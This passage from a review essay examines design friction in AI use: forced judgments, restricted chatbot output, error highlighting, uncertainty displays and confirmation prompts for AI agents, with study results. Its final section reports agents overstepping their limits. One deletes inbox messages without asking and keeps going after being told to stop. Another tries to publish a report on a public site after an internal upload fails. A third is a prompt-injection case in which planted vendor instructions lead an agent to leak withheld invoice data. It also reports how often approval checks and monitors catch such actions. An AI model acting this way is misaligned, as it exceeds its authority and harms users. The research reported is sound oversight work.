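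The failure has a few plausible explanations. Reflection can't reveal whether a particular patient will become violent. Bias is also a pattern across many cases, so each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. If the person already shares the AI's bias, their first answer will agree with the recommendation and raise no suspicion.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on longer material. Many AI tools now show the text they produce together with a plan, a list of the steps the AI proposes to take. In the experiment, 214 people used an AI for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. The researchers planted a mistake in three of the plans (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps) and carried it over into the draft.

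Participants read the plan and the draft and rated how ready each was for use. One group then chose a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed, either by picking from a list or in their own words. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback. The researchers used this feedback to judge whether participants had noticed the mistake.

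| | No forcing | Assumptions | What if | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 45 | 50 | 59 |
| Accuracy of feedback | Third | Highest | Lowest | Second |
| Overreliance | In between | Lowest | Highest | In between |
| Underreliance | Highest | Lowest | Second highest | Second lowest |
| Changed their rating | Least often | Most often | Third | Second |

The assumptions group gave significantly more accurate feedback and overrelied significantly less than the what-if group. But none of the forcing groups differed significantly from the control group on accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but this is true only in comparison with the what-if question. Task workload did not differ significantly between the groups either, so the assumptions question seems to have added little work.

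The researchers treated any changed rating as a sign that people were recalibrating their trust, even if the change made the rating worse. The assumptions group changed their ratings more often than the control group, but the difference was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for differences between people and tasks.

Ghosh and colleagues' raw accuracy results contradict their statistical model, which allowed for individual differences. In the model, the assumptions group had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order from the raw results, and it puts accuracy higher on the tasks with planted mistakes, where raw accuracy was lower. The most likely explanation is that the model accidentally predicts *inaccurate* feedback. In that case, the assumptions question significantly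 improved accuracy compared with the control group, but if the model is correct as published, the question reduced accuracy.

The control group also had reasons to examine the AI's output carefully. Its members had to rate the output and write feedback, and they could earn a bonus for doing this well. Forcing a judgment might make more difference to people who would otherwise have copied the draft into an email. The judgment also came after everyone had seen the AI's work, so nobody had an independent answer to compare it with.

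Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested warnings with and without a required written response. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to steer them, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. People given no protection followed 71.7% of the recommendations it steered them towards. Those who saw a warning when the manipulation occurred followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to the warning followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from the other two figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the written response weakened the warning, but there is no sign that the response helped.

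A milder approach is to give people only part of an explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance, but according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, showing the complete solution reduced it more. That fits the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when checking became easier. Where a designer can make an answer easy to check, doing so may well help more than making people work harder.

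Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the interventions that improve reliance, but they cite only one study for it, apparently the nutrition experiment. In nearly all the other studies they review, people decided before they saw the advice, so most of the overreliance that researchers have measured occurred among people who had already committed to an answer. Deciding first may reduce overreliance, but it does not eliminate it. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles that people give language models in decisions, mentions work in which cognitive forcing made people more inclined to defer to the AI.

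### The hard-to-read font

Psychologists have overestimated the benefits of difficulty before. In a well-known experiment, Adam Alter and colleagues gave students the Cognitive Reflection Test, the source of the bat-and-ball puzzle, in either a clear font or one that was hard to read. In the hard-to-read group, 65% answered every question correctly, compared with 10% of the others, as Collins (2025) recounts in *The study that just won't die*. The usual explanation was that struggling with the text made people distrust the first answer that came to mind.

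In 2015, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment. They found that the font slowed people down slightly but made no difference to how many puzzles they solved.

The advice is still in circulation. Collins quotes a 2025 article in *Harvard Business Review* on how to introduce AI tools, which suggests that a transcription tool could display words in a harder-to-read font to help people find and correct errors. The article links to a review by Alter and Daniel Oppenheimer, and the review's claim about fonts goes back to the original experiment. Collins has been complaining about this for almost ten years. (A transcript seems a particularly bad place to try it, since anyone looking for a wrong word has to be able to read it.)

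A forced judgment gives the reader an answer to compare with the AI's, whereas an awkward font only makes reading harder. The evidence for forcing is also better, because Buçinca and colleagues found that it led people to accept fewer errors in a task where they used AI advice. But much later work relies on that one experiment, and later papers have already begun to change its details. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, say it required users to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong, which none of its three designs did.

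### Who benefits, and who minds

A common objection to forcing people to make a judgment first is that those who enjoy thinking will use the extra step to think, while everyone else will find it tiresome and click through. If that is right, forcing widens the gap between people who were already good at using AI and people who were not.

Buçinca and colleagues looked for this by giving participants a short questionnaire on need for cognition and splitting them at the median. The half with more of it did much better in general, making the best swap 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the other half. The effects of forcing were as follows:

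| | High need for cognition: plain → forcing | Low need for cognition: plain → forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Best complete swap when the AI was wrong | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
| Trust in the AI's suggestions (out of 5) | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would like to use the system often (out of 5) | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |
| Found the task difficult (out of 5) | 2.50 → 2.70 | 3.27 → 2.96 |

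The paper concludes that forcing mostly benefited people high in need for cognition. This is true of the complete swap, where only their improvement was significant. But on the choice of ingredient, the part the AI got wrong, both halves of the sample improved significantly and by similar amounts (21 and 17 percentage points). A significant result in only one half is also weak evidence that the halves differ, especially with fewer than about 100 people in each.

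The other part of the objection does worse. Trust and liking fell significantly only among people *high* in need for cognition. The others rated the forcing designs about the same as the plain ones, and if anything found the task a little easier with them. So in this experiment, the people who complained most were the ones who gained most. (Ratings do not capture every burden, of course. A 30-second wait takes 30 seconds of everyone's time.)

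The psychiatric experiment is better evidence for the objection, since forcing failed there particularly among people low in need for cognition. It also raises a problem for Buçinca and colleagues' proposal to give such people stricter forms of forcing because they don't seem to mind them. People may tolerate a step because they pay little attention to it.

Tailoring support to the user may still be worth trying. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* treats need for cognition as an important difference between users, partly because earlier work had found that people high in it also benefited more from an explanation without a recommendation. People low in it might therefore need a different kind of support, such as a quick way to check the answer, rather than more of the same kind.

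Buçinca and colleagues also propose using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would spare people most of the effort and could greatly affect accuracy. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions and forcing has the same effects as it had on the choice of ingredient. If the designer forces a judgment on every question, people will catch about 10 more errors but lose about 48 right answers. If the AI can pick out 100 doubtful questions that include 30 of its errors, and the designer forces a judgment only on those, people will catch about 6 more errors and lose 3 or 4 right answers.

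The second policy is slightly better, but it only works if the AI can roughly estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Showing users that estimate may not be enough, because in the nutrition experiment the design that displayed the AI's confidence did no better than the one with a plain explanation. A designer could use the estimate to decide when to ask users for a judgment first.

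## Limiting access to AI text and marking its doubtful parts

Most of the experiments so far gave people one recommendation at a time, which they could accept or reject. Someone who writes a report with a chatbot gets several paragraphs, copies some sentences, rewords others and throws the rest away. The draft may contain 40 factual claims, and the writer never explicitly accepts or rejects any of them.

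Designers have tried two main ways of adding friction here. They can make the AI's text harder to get or reuse, in the hope that people will do more of the work themselves, or they can direct people's attention to the passages that may be wrong. With no single piece of advice to count, researchers have measured a wide range of outcomes, and most of them are not measures of judgment:

| Outcome | What it measures | What it leaves open |
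|---|---|---|
| Requests for AI help | Use | Whether people stopped asking when the AI was wrong or when it was right |
| Time and workload | Effort | Whether the effort went into checking |
| Sense of ownership | A feeling about the text | Whether the text is true |
| Memory of the text | How closely people dealt with the wording | Whether they would notice a mistake |
| Errors found | Judgment of wrong passages | Whether people also removed correct ones |
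| Accuracy of the final answer | Judgment as a whole | Which step improved it |

### An extra click

Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a very mild limit in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*. They gave 100 people multiple-choice questions on four topics and a button that showed a language model's answer. The task didn't involve writing, but people could choose whether to consult the AI, as they can with a chatbot. For 53 of them, pressing the button brought up a second button on topics where they had beaten the model in a five-question quiz at the start. A message next to the second button asked whether they really wanted to see the answer and compared the model's usual score on the topic with their own.

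The model was an old one even in 2024, and the researchers had lowered its accuracy further on two of the topics:

| | Foreign policy | Mathematics | Computer science | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 30% | about 30% | 60% | about 90% |
| People who got the extra click (out of 53) | 42 | 49 | 12 | 0 |
| Accuracy, group without friction | 40% | 67% | 55% | 67% |
| Accuracy, group with friction | 46% | 66% | 58% | 67% |

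The friction group looked at the AI's answer significantly less often on all four topics, and their accuracy did not change significantly on any. Collins and colleagues conclude that friction can reduce overreliance with little loss of accuracy. But if people had been accepting many wrong answers, seeing fewer of them should have made people more accurate. In mathematics, the group without friction got 67% right with an AI that was wrong most of the time, so they can't have been following it very often. They also learned after each question whether they had been right, and some said they had clicked out of curiosity or to confirm an answer they already had. The click rate in this study is therefore a measure of how often people used the AI, and only weak evidence about overreliance.

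Biology is the more worrying case. Nobody got the extra click there, yet the friction group still consulted the AI less. It was right about 90% of the time and they were right 67% of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting all its answers. The friction had spilled over to the topic where people had most to gain from the AI. Their accuracy did not suffer, but only because the other group made no better use of its answers. The friction group also tended to rate the AI lower and themselves higher on every topic, so they may have generalised from the messages about mathematics and foreign policy. (These differences were small compared with their margins of error.)

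The experiment can't separate the effect of the effort of clicking from the effect of the message. Several participants said they avoided the AI because the message said it would probably be wrong. The message was also not very reliable, because someone guessing at random on five four-option questions would get at least two right 37% of the time, which was enough to be told they were better than a model that scores 30%.

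### Longer prompts and six chatbot designs

Designers can also add friction to short requests. Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, had 29 people use a chatbot to generate short stories. To submit a prompt of fewer than 150 words, they had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times, with shorter prompts requiring more holding or sliding.

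People wrote longer prompts than with an ordinary button and felt more ownership of the stories, but they also reported more effort and frustration. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain some of the difference. In a second experiment, the software suggested ways to expand the prompt. The suggestions made prompts longer still but did not increase people's sense of ownership.

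Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six designs that change every exchange with a chatbot. Twenty-four people wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words, on topics such as whether nuclear power should meet future energy needs. They used each of the six designs once, an ordinary chatbot once and no AI once, and rated their sense of ownership from 1 to 5:

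| Approach | Design | What it does | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more from the user | Think Multiplier | Requires at least 20 words and replies with about half as many as the user wrote | 3.92 |
| | User Echo | Makes the user draft a response before the model replies | 3.04 |
| Restrict access | Hold Reveal | Shows the text only while the user holds down the keys 1, 2, 9 and 0 | 3.00 |
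| | Timer Lockout | Shows the text for 15 seconds at a time and blocks copying | 3.21 |
| Change the output | Less is More | Gives one sentence per turn | 3.38 |
| | Elenchus | Replies only with questions | 4.25 |
| None | Ordinary chatbot | | 2.00 |
| | No AI | | 4.71 |

All six designs significantly increased workload, time and ownership compared with the ordinary chatbot. Writing a paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot, 6.11 with Elenchus and 6.56 with Think Multiplier. When participants later tried to reproduce what they had written, their recall, scored from 0 to 1, averaged 0.38 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.78 for Elenchus. Every design except User Echo significantly improved recall. Participants also tried to pick out a sentence of their own from four options, and succeeded 63% of the time for the ordinary chatbot, 96% for Elenchus and 100% for Less is More. The other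 designs made no significant difference on this task.

On average, people who wrote without AI finished sooner than with any of the six designs, felt the most ownership and remembered the most (0.88). The designs could still be worthwhile if they led to better paragraphs, but Chen and Gero did not assess quality or accuracy, and they chose topics that didn't require specific factual knowledge. The experiment therefore can't show whether any of the designs would help people catch an AI's mistakes.

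User Echo is the closest of the six to the cognitive forcing designs in which people decide before they see the AI's advice. Participants contributed their own ideas, but the model could then write a fairly complete paragraph for them to adopt. Chen and Gero suggest that an initial contribution may not be enough if people can stop working afterwards. With Elenchus and Less is More, participants put most of the text together themselves. That probably explains why they remembered it better, since people tend to remember sentences they have composed, and so recall may mostly reflect who wrote the words.

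People adapted to the limits, sometimes in useful ways. With Less is More, they sent about six messages per paragraph instead of two, and one person asked in turn for a thesis, a claim, an explanation and some evidence. When the text kept disappearing, people asked for summaries short enough to take in before they vanished. Another response was "I just wrote it myself," which one person said of Timer Lockout.

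Others got round the limits. One participant padded prompts for Think Multiplier with long strings of single letters, and another pasted the model's earlier answers back in. Both met the length requirement without any extra thought. People who did follow the rules could be just as annoyed, and one complained about having to supply 100 words to get 50 back. With the two designs that restricted access, some people became occupied with getting the text back instead of developing their ideas. Chen and Gero themselves caution against treating fewer requests for help as deeper engagement. (They had also tried random capital letters and shaking text, but dropped both because people could hardly read the answers.)

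A stronger sense of ownership might help people find errors by making them take more care over the text, but it might also make them more reluctant to change it. None of these writing experiments tested which effect is stronger.

### A panel that shows how much came from the AI

Another approach keeps access unrestricted and shows writers how much they have borrowed. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an editor in which people paste any AI text they have consulted. As they write, bars at the side show how similar their draft is to that text in wording, structure, meaning and tone.

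Only four students have tried the editor, so the results are only illustrative. One noticed a bar jump after pasting in AI text, and another kept trying to lower the bars. A third concluded from the panel that they could rely on the AI *more*. The panel seems to make people aware of what they have borrowed, but it doesn't show whether that text is right. For example, a writer can lower the bar for wording by paraphrasing a false claim without correcting it.

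In the main experiment, 47 people wrote about a short story, and their answers were more similar to an AI's suggestion if they had seen it. Welzel and Vincent, who had made sure the suggestions were accurate, call this similarity "adoption". They don't treat it as overreliance, which would require evidence that the borrowing did harm.

### Highlighting likely errors at Accenture

Marking the doubtful parts of a text should help more directly, because it shows people where to look. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a field experiment in which MIT and the consulting firm Accenture tested this. Chakraborty (2024) reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that the participants were 140 of Accenture's research professionals. They had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, and could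 use as much or as little of a ChatGPT text as they liked.

The researchers used three colours. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft listed things that were in the prompt but missing from the answer. Purple marked terms that matched the prompt and other sources, and so were probably right. One group saw all three colours, one saw only orange and blue, and one saw no marks:

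| | No marks | Errors and omissions marked | Likely correct parts marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions found | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

In the first summary, the group without marks also missed 31% more errors than the groups with marks, and in the second it missed 10% more. Catching mistakes in the draft mattered a great deal, because 60% to 80% of the text people submitted was identical to ChatGPT's.

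The researchers call the version with two colours "medium friction" and conclude that it best balanced accuracy and speed. The likely reason is that the purple marks drew attention to passages that mostly needed no change, so reading them took time but did not reveal any mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence about what to mark than about how much friction to add. The orange and blue marks hardly count as friction, since they save people the work of searching. They are more like the blue path in the maze experiments, which made wrong answers easier to spot.

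Even with this help, people missed almost half of the omissions, which were listed right below the draft, so marking a problem doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

The marks were also better than a real product could easily provide. The researchers made them partly by hand and told participants that they came from a hypothetical tool. They also planted some errors that they left unmarked, but the article doesn't report results for these separately, so we don't know whether the marks made people less careful with the rest of the text. It also doesn't report how many correct statements people removed, which matters because a group that deleted everything in orange would have scored very well on errors found.

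Accenture had an interest in the outcome. Its innovation centre had developed the tool, its employees took part, and Chakraborty, who co-wrote the article, is its chief responsible AI officer. His separate account appeared in *Fortune* as a sponsor's commentary. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but an independent test with marks produced by working software would be more convincing.

The three groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they had become more aware of the kinds of errors to look for. Renée Gosline, who worked on the experiment at MIT, sees this as a sign that users are overconfident (Stackpole, *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*). A simpler explanation is that people who correct the passages in orange don't need to learn what AI errors look like, so those who saw the marks may have been right to report no more awareness than the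 others. If so, the benefit would end when the marks were removed.

### Marks that come from the model

A working tool would have to find the doubtful passages itself. Its marks would help people who would otherwise check very little, but may harm the most careful readers. Suppose a draft contains 40 claims, 8 of them wrong, and the tool marks 10, of which 5 are wrong. Someone with time to check 10 claims will find 5 errors by checking the marked ones, compared with an average of 2 by choosing at random. But someone who would have checked all 40 and now checks only the marked ones will miss the 3 errors among the other 30.

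When doubtful passages are marked, readers may reasonably assume that someone has checked the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, acknowledges this risk. One common way to detect uncertainty is to generate several answers and see whether they agree, but this fails when the model repeats the same false claim every time, because the most consistent errors get the lowest uncertainty scores.

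Another method uses the probability that the model gave each word as it generated the text. This differs slightly from a measure of doubt about facts. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big" but give a high probability to the figure that follows, and it may also give a high probability to a wrong date.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a model that was right on four of them. They could also search the web and open links. One group saw each uncertain word shaded in red, one saw a score for each step of the reasoning, one saw a single score for the whole answer, and one saw no display of uncertainty. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more, and the scores for each step made people less likely to consult outside sources. None of the displays reliably improved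 accuracy.

These displays may have reassured people. If only a few words in a paragraph are red, the rest looks safe, and a diagram full of scores can make the checking seem already done. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the concern about unmarked text. The contrast with Accenture also suggests that the accuracy of the marks matters a lot, because the researchers there had helped to place them.

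*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) also found poor results from highlighting uncertain words. Its 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with a model's advice. Some saw the advice with its uncertain words highlighted, some saw it with a disclaimer, and some got advice that only implied the answer, so they had to work it out. Highlighting affected reliance the least of the three and lowered people's opinion of the advice. In general, the interventions reduced overreliance but also made people follow less of the good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice, and only on the logic questions.

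### Explanations and confidence figures

A mark shows people where to look, but they still have to find out what is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people respond to AI errors and concludes that links to sources help more reliably because they make checking easier. Explanations on their own can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that nearly every study measures reliance, but few measure whether people became suspicious or checked anything.

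If fluent explanations hide errors, a bare confidence figure might be better. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two in decision tasks. One hundred students solved visual puzzles in which they had to infer the missing panel of a pattern, and 80 others answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on six out of ten questions in both. Depending on their group, people saw only its answer, or its answer with an explanation or with the probability it gave to each option. (One group in the puzzle experiment had no AI, and another saw a heatmap of the image.)

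| | Right AI answers followed | Wrong AI answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visual puzzles** | | | |
| AI explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% (calculated) |
| Probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| **Logic questions** | | | |
| Answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| AI explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

These measure judgment, because they count right and wrong advice separately. In the visual puzzles, people who saw probabilities corrected more than twice as many errors as those who read an explanation. But the differences between the displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.055), and with 20 people in each group they may be due to chance. The explanations and probabilities also came from different models, which could have made different kinds of mistakes. Accuracy was about the same whatever people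 saw alongside the AI's answer.

In the logic questions, the AI's explanations worked best. People who read them followed the most right answers, corrected the most wrong ones, and were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. (The paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors. One set is probably a copying mistake, so the result for accuracy, which the paper also supports with separate comparisons between groups, is the safer of the two.)

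Cohen and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps more when it takes the same form as the problem. A reader can compare a verbal argument with a verbal question line by line, but has to translate a description of a visual pattern back into shapes. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when they made checking much easier. The probabilities were also less informative for the logic questions, because the AI often assigned wrong answers very high probabilities.

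In an earlier experiment with the visual puzzles, 27 people answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation or a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and did not improve further. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. If researchers had measured only confidence, they would have credited the explanation with the improvement.

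The probabilities in the visual puzzles contained useful information. Cohen and colleagues calculated how accurate the answers would have been if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice had a much higher probability than its second, and kept the participant's answer otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5%, although the participants had seen the same probabilities.

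## Confirmation steps and warnings before an AI acts

A false claim in a chatbot's draft does no harm until somebody uses the draft. An AI agent can operate software as well as write text, so it may delete a folder or send an email before anyone checks its work. The usual safeguard is to ask the user for confirmation before the agent runs a command, buys something or sends a message. Users can then overrely on the agent by approving a harmful action, or underrely on it by refusing a harmless one.

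The software around the model has to enforce the confirmation step, because the model may not follow an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox without asking and continued after she told it to stop.

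Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asked for approval before it submitted an order or sent an email. People seem to want this kind of check. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) were happy to hand over procedural tasks such as looking things up, but wanted to make important decisions themselves, especially financial ones that are hard to reverse. One wanted to see the top three options and choose one before confirming. If an agent asks for confirmation only after it has picked a hotel, the user can reject that hotel but can't see the alternatives.

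### What a useful approval requires

To stop a harmful action, a person has to notice the confirmation request, understand what the action would do, judge whether it is acceptable, and be willing to refuse. If failures at these four steps are independent, someone who succeeds at each step 90% of the time will stop only about 66% of harmful actions (0.9⁴).

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which began with a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, found that users are often unaware when their oversight lapses, which makes problems harder to notice. Other users choose not to see confirmation requests at all. In 80 of the 290 incident reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined, users had let the agent approve its own actions because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

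The same collection includes 31 reports in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully doesn't know what they are approving.

Even a user who understands a confirmation request may lack the facts to judge it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user cannot tell from the request that the file contains the rows they wanted to withhold.

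A full record of an agent's steps shows what it did, but people are not very good at checking such records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who reviewed a step-by-step trace missed small errors that had large effects.

Finally, refusing has an immediate cost, since the work stops, whereas the harm from approving is uncertain and may come much later. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The agent may also respond to an obstacle by trying another route. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which the company's own coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. (An automated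 check stopped it.)

### Habituation to security warnings and drug alerts

Security researchers studied ignored warnings long before AI agents existed. In 2015, Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues repeatedly showed security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. This is habituation, in which attention to a signal weakens as it is repeated.

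In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the group followed people through a five-day working week and found that their attention to warnings partly recovered between days and declined less when the warnings' appearance changed. The group then ran a three-week field experiment with the permission warnings people see when installing phone apps. People heeded these warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller among those whose warnings kept changing.

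Habituation is therefore more than laziness, and designers can slow it. But a new colour or layout only helps people notice a prompt. It doesn't help someone who can't tell what the script will do. Habits may also carry over from one kind of prompt to another. Hossain and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which people accepted consent requests without much thought if they resembled familiar boilerplate. Users may therefore accept even an agent's first request without much thought if it looks like a cookie notice.

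Medicine has a similar problem. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy or an interaction with another drug, and the doctor can override the warning. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts.

Many of those overrides may have been correct. In 2014, Karen Nanji and colleagues published an analysis of more than 157,000 alerts about outpatients' prescriptions, of which clinicians had overridden just over half. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for alerts about kidney function, although clinicians overrode more than three-quarters of each kind. The override rate alone therefore doesn't show how often clinicians were right to dismiss an alert.

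The same caution applies to AI agents. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful, and two users each refuse 30, so both have an approval rate of 97%. The first user's refusals include all 10 harmful requests, while the second refuses at random and stops an average of 0.3 harmful actions.

### Approval rates for coding agents

That is also the real approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put it at 93%. The company suspects that many users approve prompts by reflex, but notes that they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. So people do refuse when they have something they can assess. But a plan also leaves more room for disagreement, while most individual commands are routine steps in work the user wants done. The difference between the two rates doesn't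 show how many harmful commands users approve.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

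Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, little more than half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, although Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been hastier to begin with. Repetition within the session can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about 83% of them even near the start. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, or they may not have understood the commands.

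The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose and may have been less careful than usual. The comparison also leaves out harmless commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode does not seem to block everything, since an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions in Anthropic's tests. But that version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, a higher miss rate than the experiment's 11%. Anthropic published the experiment to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

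Users were already moving away from approving each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

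Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but interruptions would increase somewhat anyway, because a user who approves each action can refuse it without interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start. The reasons for interrupting are more informative. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Users were clearly paying some attention, but mostly to whether the work was going well. An interruption also comes too late to stop something the agent has already done, such as sending an email.

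### Asking less often

If people pay less attention to prompts that keep repeating, they should answer more carefully when there are fewer. Yan tested one way to reduce the number of prompts in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action, and another left the review to an AI model. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

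| | User approves each action | AI model reviews each action | User sets standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked (calculated) | about 60% | about 54% | about 40% |
| Permission prompts per person | 18 | – | 10.9 |

(The percentages follow from the number of unrequested actions that went ahead under the rules, 148 out of 245, and the reported differences between the groups.)

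The people with rules saw far fewer prompts, but they blocked the fewest unrequested actions. Most of them hadn't really decided anything in advance, because 114 of their 140 rules were "ask". They then approved the prompts they saw, and users explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. They also saved little effort, because setting the rules took most of the time they gained from seeing fewer prompts.

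A simple theory of fatigue would predict the opposite result. Perhaps people felt that they had already dealt with the risks when they set the rules, but this is a guess, and the groups differed in several ways at once. It's also notable how much better people did here than in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants judged examples of each kind of action beforehand, the actions were familiar ones such as spending and deleting, and more than a third of them were unrequested, so people had frequent reasons to refuse. (How attention suffers when errors are rare matters for deciding whether a step is worthwhile at all.)

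Another way to cut the number of prompts is to focus on actions that users can't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action is reversible, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation if it isn't. Such actions may be rare. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about 8 times in 1,000 actions. However, Claude classified the actions, often without seeing the whole system, and an action that looks reversible can still be hard to undo.

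*When Should Users Check?* (2025) models how often an agent should ask the user for confirmation, with the effort of undoing actions as a central factor. Checking each action takes a fixed amount of time, while checking only at the end risks a long search for the mistake and a lot of work to redo. Participants were content with fewer confirmations when the agent was accurate. One said they would rather do the job themselves than check every step.

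### Showing the consequences of an action

Hossain and colleagues kept the number of prompts the same and changed what the prompts showed. They had 80 volunteers make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests, half of which violated the user's instructions. Each person used one of four designs, and each design after the first added something to the previous one:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
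|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

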